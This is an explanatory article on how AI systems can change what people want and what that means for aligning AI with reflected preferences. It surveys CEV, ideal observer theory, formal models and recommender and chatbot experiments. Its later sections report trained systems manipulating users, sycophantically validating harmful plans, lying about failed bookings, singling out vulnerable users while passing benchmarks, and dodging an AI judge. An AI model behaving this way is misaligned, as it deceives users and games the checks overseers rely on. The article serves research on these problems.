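# How AI systems shift human preferences, and what this means for aligning AI with what people would want after reflection

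## The proposal to align AI with reflected preferences, and why influence is a problem for it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Most alignment methods work from people's present wishes, such as the instructions they type, the answers they rate higher, or the videos they click on. A different proposal is to aim at a reflection target, which is what people would want after reflecting well, with better information and more time than they have now. This is difficult because AI systems can change what people want. If an AI helps somebody reflect and then acts on the preferences they reach, it may have helped produce those preferences.

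How serious this is depends on whether an AI has an incentive to change people's preferences and whether it changes them in practice. These are separate questions, because a system may never act on the incentive, and it can change people a good deal without having one.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the ideal observer

The simplest argument for aligning AI with reflected preferences is that people are often mistaken about how to get what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so someone who knows this and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition".

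Wishes can also conflict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap. And people have wishes they would disown. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he gives public-spirited reasons. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so an AI that took his decision at face value would serve him badly.

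Yudkowsky's own reflection target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), covers all of humanity. It is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky lists three problems an extrapolation can have. It may have spread, meaning that the person's future wishes are unpredictable. It may be muddled, as with someone who would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. It may also be distant, meaning that the present person could not understand it even with explanation. When spread and muddle are too large, the AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want instead. He warned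 in the same text that he might scrap the idea within a year.

Moral philosophers had a similar idea well before anyone applied it to AI. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an ethical claim about something means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes this formula and Firth's description of the observer as someone who knows all the non-ethical facts and can picture them all. Firth accepted that a believable account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God." Kawall considers Firth's perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view, and adds that philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as earlier ideal observer theorists.

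Firth was analysing moral language, and his observer is nobody in particular, whereas CEV starts from the minds of living people. Both still need somebody to specify the ideal conditions. Ben-Moshe points out that one cannot define these as the conditions in which the observer gets the right answers, because the observer's reactions are what make an answer right. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this constraint. A person cannot pick a standard of wisdom by consulting a wiser self, since "wiser" has no meaning until the standard exists. The extrapolation has to start from the current self's judgement and proceed in stages, with each improved version choosing the standard for the next.

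### Predicted reflection and AI-assisted reflection

A reflection target can take two forms, and influence threatens them in different ways.

In predicted reflection, the AI works out what a person would want under ideal conditions, without anyone having to reflect. CEV works this way. Yudkowsky describes an AI that would use a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what would happen if they had new knowledge inserted into their mind, spent a year thinking, or had fifty more years to grow up. In AI-assisted reflection, real people do the thinking while an AI supplies facts, arguments and questions, and the AI then follows their conclusions.

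In AI-assisted reflection, the person can object during the process. Predicted reflection offers much less of a check, because the AI may report a wish that the person does not recognise, and the person cannot easily tell whether it is a deep insight or a modelling error. But a prediction made without talking to the person does not influence them while they are making up their mind. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to work this way, guessing that it would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies.

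Even a silent AI would not avoid influence entirely. Yudkowsky noticed that the output of CEV would be one of the main forces shaping the future it had to predict, and in 2004 he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid an infinite regress. He also hoped that CEV would give humanity time to grow up, after which people's direct votes could take over. But people would grow up in a world the AI had arranged, so real reflection under AI influence would gradually replace predicted reflection. A more immediate problem is that the extrapolation starts from people as they are now, so if AI products have already shifted what they want, the prediction will include that shift.

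### The circularity worry

Suppose a hospital nurse is deciding whether to leave for an office job, and talks it over with an AI adviser for several months. The adviser chooses which facts to bring up and in what order, and asks about some of her worries more than others. By the end, she cares more about pay and regular hours, and less about bedside work, than she did at the start. She asks the adviser to write her applications, takes an office job and says the advice was excellent, which is true by her new preferences. If the adviser had spent those months asking about the patients who remembered her, she might have stayed in nursing and called that advice excellent too.

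The worry runs as follows:

1. The AI's target is whatever the person wants after reflecting.
2. The AI takes part in the reflection, so what the person ends up wanting depends partly on what the AI did.
3. The person uses those final preferences to judge whether the AI served her well, and her judgement covers the help it gave along the way.
4. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the AI helped her without steering her, because successful steering would have earned her approval too.

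The nurse's approval cannot show whether the adviser steered her. One fix is to have her judge the adviser by the preferences she held at the beginning, but then every change of mind counts against the AI, including the changes that reflection was meant to produce. In the extreme case, this leads to lock-in, where the AI keeps her preferences as they were when it learned them, even if she would have changed her mind.

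The circle is a bigger problem if reflection can lead to many different answers. If nearly every sensible way of thinking it over led the nurse to the same answer, the adviser's choices would hardly matter. Carlsmith argues that nobody can count on this. He criticises the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He thinks human minds contain a tangle of beliefs, habits and sentiments, not a finished list of values. The idealisation procedure has to make values out of that tangle, so one cannot simply instruct it to leave the person's values alone.

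Supplying all the relevant information does not obviously help, because the order may matter. The order in which someone reads novels or has experiences might greatly change the values they end up with, even if they eventually go through everything. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain book, free of falsehoods and logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists. The altruist sees the book as brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. On this account, a person's approval at the end is weak evidence that the change was good, since a process that turned them into a fanatic for making paperclips could also convince them that their new values were right. The circularity worry therefore arises even without AI.

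One way to distinguish brainwashing from insight might be to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker can talk people into anything, the values people get from that speaker are suspect. Carlsmith thinks this test has some force but also casts doubt on ordinary attachments, since people become attached to whichever home town or family they grow up with. The test also misses cases like the egoist novel, which persuades through its content.

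Carlsmith's thought experiments show that reflection procedures could diverge, but not how often they do. He allows that they might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, he doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Such partial agreement would let a reflection target rule out gross mistakes, but it would help the nurse much less, since both of her careers are reasonable. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are best treated as advisers, whom a person may follow or refuse, and that at some point the person has to choose.

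### Influence, incentives and manipulation

Here, an AI influences a person's preferences when those preferences develop differently than they would have without the AI. Such influence is not objectionable in itself. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and people are often grateful for it. Reflection without any outside influence would probably be poor. CEV even requires some influence of this kind, since Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell.

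An AI's influence may still deserve more suspicion than a teacher's because of how developers train AI systems. Developers commonly represent a person's preferences with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts in training, and for a myopic system only the next step counts. When the reward comes from the person's reactions, such as clicks or reported satisfaction, a system can earn more by serving the person's preferences better or by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

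Much of the research on this second route comes from Micah Carroll, who did this work as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. A 2022 paper simulated recommender systems that shift their users' preferences, and a 2023 paper examined when such influence counts as manipulation. A 2024 paper proposed a general model, the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which an AI's actions can change the reward function of the person it serves.

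*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content and endorses what happened, though she might have found it horrifying when she made her original request.

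Alice's assistant has an influence incentive because every policy (rule for choosing actions) that best meets its objective also influences her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, under which a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The paper also describes a way to look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from the AI's decisions, through what they affect, to its reward, and checking whether any path runs through the person's state of mind. Such a path can exist without an influence incentive, since the best policy might not use it. Longer horizons make the path more useful. A recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but it could do so gradually over many steps.

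An incentive to influence people's preferences does not guarantee that a system will do so, because limited data, too little training or low capacity can keep it from finding the behaviour that its training would reward. Systems can also influence people without that incentive. For example, a language model that learns to imitate text from the internet can pick up manipulative habits from the people who wrote it.

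Manipulation is harder to define than influence, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on a single definition. They describe four things a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about machine minds, and they hold designers responsible whether or not a system has intent in this sense. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. It is one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person generally knows that somebody is trying to change their mind and can resist. Not every apparent case of manipulation involves harm. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and many people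 would call that a benefit, although one could object that it bypasses deliberation.

The nurse's adviser might score low on all of these except possibly harm. Perhaps no reward depended on her choice, the system planned nothing, and she knew throughout that it was offering arguments. The circle remains, because influence alone creates it. A ban on manipulation would therefore not be enough to protect AI-assisted reflection, and it would also be difficult to enforce. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system changed them can itself prompt them to say yes, and that designers often do not understand the strategies their systems have learned.

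It is also difficult to decide whether an AI's influence harmed someone, because harm requires a comparison. If the baseline is the person's initial state, every significant change counts as harm, even though people change anyway and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Carroll and colleagues discuss a better baseline, the natural shift, which is how a person's preferences would have changed without the AI. They also cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. That definition still requires a standard for "better off". The nurse in her office job may be better off by the preferences she ended with and worse off by the ones she started with, and knowing what she would have done without the adviser doesn't settle which preferences to use.

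## Formal models of serving someone whose preferences the AI can change

Researchers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. An MDP normally has one fixed reward function, so it does not distinguish between Alice's wishes before and after her assistant soothes her worries about health.

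The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues extends a standard Markov decision process (MDP) to include the person's cognitive state, which is everything in their mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action may score well under one state and badly under another. The AI's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world.

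The paper defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output from data on how they judge things in their current state. On this definition, someone who keeps clicking on clickbait may count as preferring it, and a meal can change a person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather separate moods and mistaken beliefs from real preferences, but they doubt that anyone can do this reliably.

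Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing. Their definition of an influence incentive is broad enough to include side effects. Suppose a system's reward depends only on how random its actions are, and random actions happen to change the user. The system then has an influence incentive, even though the change itself does not increase its reward. Under some earlier definitions, this would be an accident.

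### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing him the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same actions at −100 and 100. Bob in his natural state therefore wants the system never to show him the theories, but Bob as a conspiracy theorist always wants it to, so no policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

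The paper's "real-time reward" scores each step by Bob's state at that step and adds up the scores. Recommender systems that use RL come close to this, because their reward is usually engagement, and people click according to their state at the time. In Bob's case, the first act of influence scores -100, and every later one scores 100 because he is then judged by his changed state. Over two steps, constant influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system does better by leaving him alone. Over longer periods influence scores higher, by 100 to 30 over three steps and 800 to 100 over ten.

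Concluding from these scores that Bob is better off converted assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which this assumption leads to an odd result. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in their influenced state. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, but real-time reward still favours influence at every step except the last, because the influenced version scores everything higher.

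If natural Bob minded influence so much, perhaps he should have given it a much lower score, and an even lower one when many steps lie ahead. But converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each could keep adjusting his scores to offset the other's indefinitely.

### Why shortening the horizon is not enough

The paper's Theorem 1 extends the reasoning in Bob's case. It covers a person with two possible cognitive states, in a world without chance, where one action moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average score after the change than any policy can earn without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the higher average continues, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. Bob's case does not quite fit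 the theorem, because doing nothing brings natural Bob back, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem does not establish how often real people meet its condition.

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave natural Bob alone, but it would still serve clickbait. In another of the paper's examples, a misleading headline scores higher than honest news at first, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and later scores fall. A system accounts for that later loss only if it looks further ahead, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

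Lengthening the horizon can create incentives for influence as well as remove them, because some kinds of influence take many steps to carry out or to produce reward. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence is the best policy at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and at no others. A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. A recommender might pick whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, which looks like a one-step choice. But if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it can approach the policy that long-horizon RL would find.

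### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions they use for scoring. The last column gives each objective's best policy for Bob over three or more steps, starting from his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Best policy for Bob |
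|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Influence |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Influence |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, with all influence forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing |
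| Privileged reward | One chosen version of Bob | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob the AI could bring about | Do nothing |

Most of these objectives protect Bob, but each of them fails in some other case. Four matter most for reflection.

**Initial reward** risks locking in a person's existing preferences, though it seems safe because the AI cannot raise its score by changing the standard it is scored against. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him one, and to convert him back if he stopped believing. A therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy thought patterns might encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since a person who is locked in may ask to stay that way.

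**Final reward** has the opposite problem. It assumes that people judge best in hindsight, after their views have matured, but it lets the AI influence them freely because it ignores their earlier selves' objections. Even over a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10, since the converted Bob scores the step that converted him. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can earn a high rating through flattery or by hiding information.

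The **privileged reward** objective evaluates everything using one chosen reward function. In Bob's case, most people's intuitions suggest that using the reward function from his natural state gives the right result and using the one from his converted state gives the wrong result. The objective works well if the designers choose the right function, but the model provides no method for choosing it.

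**ParetoUD** avoids the choice by requiring that every reachable version of the person like the policy at least as much as they like inaction, a condition called unambiguous desirability (the "UD"). Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because it is natural Bob's favourite policy.

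ParetoUD does sometimes allow the AI to act. In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The AI may then steer Taylor towards either career. But each future Taylor prefers their own career, and ParetoUD does not rank one above the other. The nurse and her adviser are in a similar position. All of a person's possible selves may agree that some help is better than none, but the AI would still choose which of those selves the person becomes.

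### Where reflection targets fit in the model

Carroll and colleagues classify both coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and Firth's ideal observer as forms of privileged reward. The judge is an idealised person, whose cognitive state they call unreachable because no policy could put someone in it. For simplicity, their main analysis covers only reachable states.

Using an ideal judge does remove one incentive to influence the person, provided the ideal depends only on what they were like before the AI acted. The AI then cannot earn a better score by changing them afterwards. For example, Natural Bob's idealised judgement stays the same whether or not the AI converts him.

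Finding out what the ideal judge would say is difficult. We could try to infer it from people's ordinary, biased feedback, but we would need to know how their biases distort it. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that, in general, nobody can learn both people's biases and their preferences from behaviour alone. We could instead try to put the person in conditions where their feedback would be free of bias, but they would then have to be like Firth's all-knowing observer. So the evidence about an ideal self has to come from actual people.

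If the AI keeps updating its estimate from conversations with those people, what it tells them will affect the estimate. An AI that aimed at a fixed ideal would have no reason to corrupt its own evidence. But nobody can calculate a score against that ideal, so developers would have to train the system on the current estimate instead. The system could then raise its score by changing what people say, which may bring back the incentive that a fixed ideal removes in theory.

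Even a perfect estimate of a person's preferences would not prevent an AI from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He does not pursue this on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he comes to dislike it and scores every further step of that life at −10. An AI that serves his original reward function will make him a poet and keep him one, which turns him into someone who rejects that reward function. The AI gains nothing from this change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted.

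A defender of CEV could reply that an idealised Derek would take his later misery into account. He might, but extra information may not be enough, because Derek's ambition never depended on being happy. One limitation Carroll and colleagues list is that the model's reward functions cannot directly score changes in the person. An ideal judge who cared about how the AI changes people could rule out Derek's fate, but the designers would also need to know whether the judge would care about this.

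AI-assisted reflection looks more like final reward, because the person's judgement at the end decides whether the help was good. Carroll and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is an inference from the definitions, and it holds only in part. If developers train the adviser on people's verdicts after reflecting, it has the same incentive as Bob's system under final reward. If they train it on something else and merely have it follow the person's conclusions, it may have no such incentive, though it can still influence those conclusions.

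Philosophers have faced a similar choice over nudges, which are attempts to steer people's decisions without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing people's preferences, and he suggested asking for their approval both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his test to long sequences of actions. Applied to reflection, Pettigrew's test would rule out an adviser's steering if the person would have rejected it at the start, but it would also rule out insights that the person could welcome only after having them.

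### Good and bad influence with the same mathematics

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic. When tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energetic, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. The scores and the effects of the actions on her state are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

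If both intuitions are correct, no objective based only on the mathematics can give the right answer in both cases. A fuller model could separate them by including whether Bob's beliefs are accurate and what happens to Diana's health, since conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that designers could include every relevant fact for an AI that works in all areas of life. Somebody would also have to decide which facts are relevant, so the line between good and bad influence has to come from outside the model.

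In these examples, the authors chose the scores and assumed that the AI knows exactly how each action changes the person and can always choose to do nothing. They describe the cases as proofs that failures exist, which is enough to show that none of the eight objectives is safe everywhere. Toy cases cannot show how often real systems fail in these ways. The assumption of full knowledge strengthens one conclusion, because the conflict between Bob's two selves remains even when the AI knows everything about both of them.

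The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that ordinary ideas about manipulation may not separate acceptable from unacceptable influence either. People tend to call influence counsel when the resulting choice still seems to come from the listener's own free will, and manipulation when it seems to come from the speaker's. Byrnes thinks this wrongly treats the will as uncaused, since even a person's deepest desires depend on their biology, their circumstances, and what other people have told them. The better an AI can predict how each remark will change someone, the harder it becomes to say which of their choices are really their own. People also tend to use "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike.

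Byrnes considers several more precise definitions and finds none he could use. Penalising an AI for every departure from what the person would have wanted without it could mean penalising it for telling them true facts. An AI that did not care what people ended up believing would avoid steering them, but it would also be bad at explaining difficult ideas, since a good teacher notices confusion and tries to clear it up. A third option is to call influence good when it moves people towards what they would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he does not know how to train an AI to want it. The definition would also be circular for anyone who needs AI help to find out what they would conclude after such reflection.

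Byrnes calls his conclusion a guess, and he sets a demanding standard by asking for a concept precise enough to restrain a very capable AI that has strong goals of its own. People help each other without a precise definition of manipulation, and human judgement might be good enough for more modest systems. Some cases are also clear, such as lying to Bob to change his vote, which is manipulation on almost any account. The argument is strongest for an adviser who says only true things but chooses which of them to say, as the nurse's adviser might.

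### Role-based norms and limits on preference change

If the line has to come from outside the model, it could come from the AI's social role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising anyone's preferences. They accept that aiming at better-informed preferences helps when someone changes their mind because they learned something, but not when their values change through drift, a deliberate choice or a new way of life, since the new preferences may be no more informed than the old ones. They also find it far from clear how to put ideal observer theories or CEV into practice.

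Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant does not assume it knows a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets their values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. In their view, the people affected by such systems should negotiate and agree on these standards. They point out that chatbot training already works a little like this, since raters often judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than simply reporting what they would enjoy.

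This means the nurse's approval at the end would no longer settle whether her adviser acted well, because other people could check whether the adviser presented both careers fairly. But people would now have to define "acceptable" instead of "good influence," and Byrnes's problem returns when they try. AI systems can also change the preferences of the people who set the standards, so the standards could drift.

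Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how an AI may change people's preferences while it tries to improve their lives. They consider ParetoUD too conservative, since it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and they regard some influence as unavoidable. They sketch five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
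- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret what happened when they judge it from their final state.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no help at all.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences should not grow.
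- **Empowerment:** when the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Together, these constraints can distinguish cases that a DR-MDP cannot. Conspiracy theories would probably increase the factual errors behind Bob's preferences, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, because Bob endorses his conversion once he is converted. The limits on influence and error could still rule out that conversion.

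The proposal is more a framework than a working method, because Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distances between preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They describe their constraints as normative choices, not the only correct ones. The nurse example shows how much can depend on those settings. Her adviser might tell her nothing false, move her preferences only slightly and leave her satisfied, whichever career she chose. If she was nearly undecided at the start, a shift small enough to satisfy every constraint could still determine which career that was.

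## Simulated recommenders and chatbots that learn to change their users

Even if influencing people is the best policy in theory, training may never find it. To see what systems learn, researchers have trained recommenders and chatbots on simulated users. Simulation lets researchers read the users' preferences directly, which no real platform can do, and avoids experimenting on real people.

### Recommenders that move their users' tastes

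*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each user's preferences and each piece of content as points on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so a perfect match scores 1 and an opposite scores −1. At each step the recommender offers a mix of content and the user clicks on one item, favouring items that suit them and items that are common in the mix.

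The simulated users' preferences drift towards what they expect to see. They assume that future feeds will exaggerate the current one, so if one kind of item is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common later. They tend to adopt preferences that would make such feeds more engaging, but give nine-tenths of the weight to what they like now. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

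The simulation was also designed so that users with preferences in certain parts of the circle click more predictably, which produces more engagement because they pick closer matches. Users start at around 130 degrees and are most predictable at 80 and 270 degrees, with 270 producing more engagement. On a feed of random content, most users drift to 80, which is nearby. A recommender that used RL to maximise long-run engagement drove them instead to 270, on the far side of the circle.

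A myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The effects of users' later preferences did not count toward its objective, so its influence was a side effect of how it served them at each step.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

To discourage these shifts, Carroll and colleagues changed the recommender's reward for each click. The penalised reward adds up three scores for the clicked item, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and their natural shift. A recommender scores lower on the last two if it moves users' preferences far from where they started or from where they would have gone anyway.

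Ideally, the natural shift would describe how preferences change in a user who knows all the available content and fully controls that change. Such a user resembles Firth's ideal observer and is just as hard to find, so Carroll and colleagues substituted a user on a random feed.

The table gives each recommender's average total per user. Some sums are off by a hundredth or two because of rounding.

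| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | Same clicks, initial preferences | Same clicks, natural shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement, but the items users clicked on were worth roughly nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty removed most of this problem, but it also cut the RL recommender's engagement by about 30%, to below the ordinary myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

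These results came from training on the simulated users and reading their true preferences. Real developers see only clicks, so the researchers also tested whether a model could infer preferences from clicks. They generated 10,000 click histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. The model predicts a user's next preferences, then uses an assumed rule for how people choose to turn these into a predicted click. Training adjusts the model when the predicted click is wrong. The model can then simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed. It estimates a natural shift by inferring a user's initial preferences from later clicks, then predicting how those preferences would change under a random feed.

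Recommenders trained entirely inside this learned model behaved much as before. Measured by the users' true preferences, the penalised RL system had a combined score of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. Estimates from the learned model ranked the two systems correctly but gave the unpenalised one 7.17, more than double its true score. A company using this method would have only the estimate, so it would underestimate the damage done by its most manipulative recommender.

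The penalty's success is only limited evidence that it would help real users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and real settings may not have that property. They also scored the penalised system on the same measure they had trained it to maximise, so its high combined score shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that users were better off.

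A random feed is also a doubtful stand-in for life without a recommender's influence, because people who stop using a recommender do not start reading a random sample of everything online. They ask friends, follow habits and search for things. The penalty also applies to changes that the user would welcome. The penalised RL recommender's clicks even fit users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which looks like a mild form of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues accept that keeping preferences static is undesirable, and they combine several imperfect standards as a hedge.

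### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose what to show, a chatbot can flatter, argue and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, other language models rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

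The experiments used four settings: conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice on a risky choice, and political questions. The chatbot had ordinary safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful plans when users wanted encouragement and agreeing with their political views, however extreme. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through. Versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

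At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made all but 2% of the therapy users reward sound advice instead of harmful validation. The chatbot learned to recognise the remaining 2% from their background information and behaved badly only with them. It did so even when this information did not describe them as gullible. On public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, this chatbot scored no worse than the original model.

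Mixing safety examples into the training data did little as a safeguard, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In the therapy setting, the added examples improved the chatbot's benchmark scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A second safeguard, using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead started talking users out of booking at all, which the judge was less likely to catch.

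In most of these cases, the chatbot wins approval by harmful means without changing what the user wants. The therapy users already wanted validation, and the chatbot deceived the booking users about a fact. The advice setting comes closest to a preference shift, because the chatbot's advice affected what undecided users did, and their experience then affected their ratings. But the researchers had programmed those users to enjoy the harmful choice, a setup the researchers call unrealistic.

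The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. So manipulation occurred even with a short horizon, but the study did not test the slow influence that the nurse's adviser could have had over several months.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

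Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users like theirs is enough to create the risk, since the chatbot found its targets even when they made up only 2% of users. They do not claim that such users are typical, but they argue that some real people probably do reward bad answers, because people like validation, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it does not establish how many such people there are or how easily a chatbot could identify them from what they type.

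A later experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. It had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values. The simulated group ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real group, but the simulations picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

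In conversation, the simulated users were also far more flattering and agreeable than real people. When they became more agreeable, the chatbot became less sycophantic in its next reply, whereas with real people it became more sycophantic, which in turn predicted more agreeableness from them. A simulation could therefore miss an escalation that happens with real users, and could also show problems that real users would not cause. Kirk and colleagues tested a simple simulation method and note that newer methods are more advanced.

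### Training on feedback from real people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

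OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on the users' reaction. That decision resembles the final reward objective, which also relies on approval after the fact.

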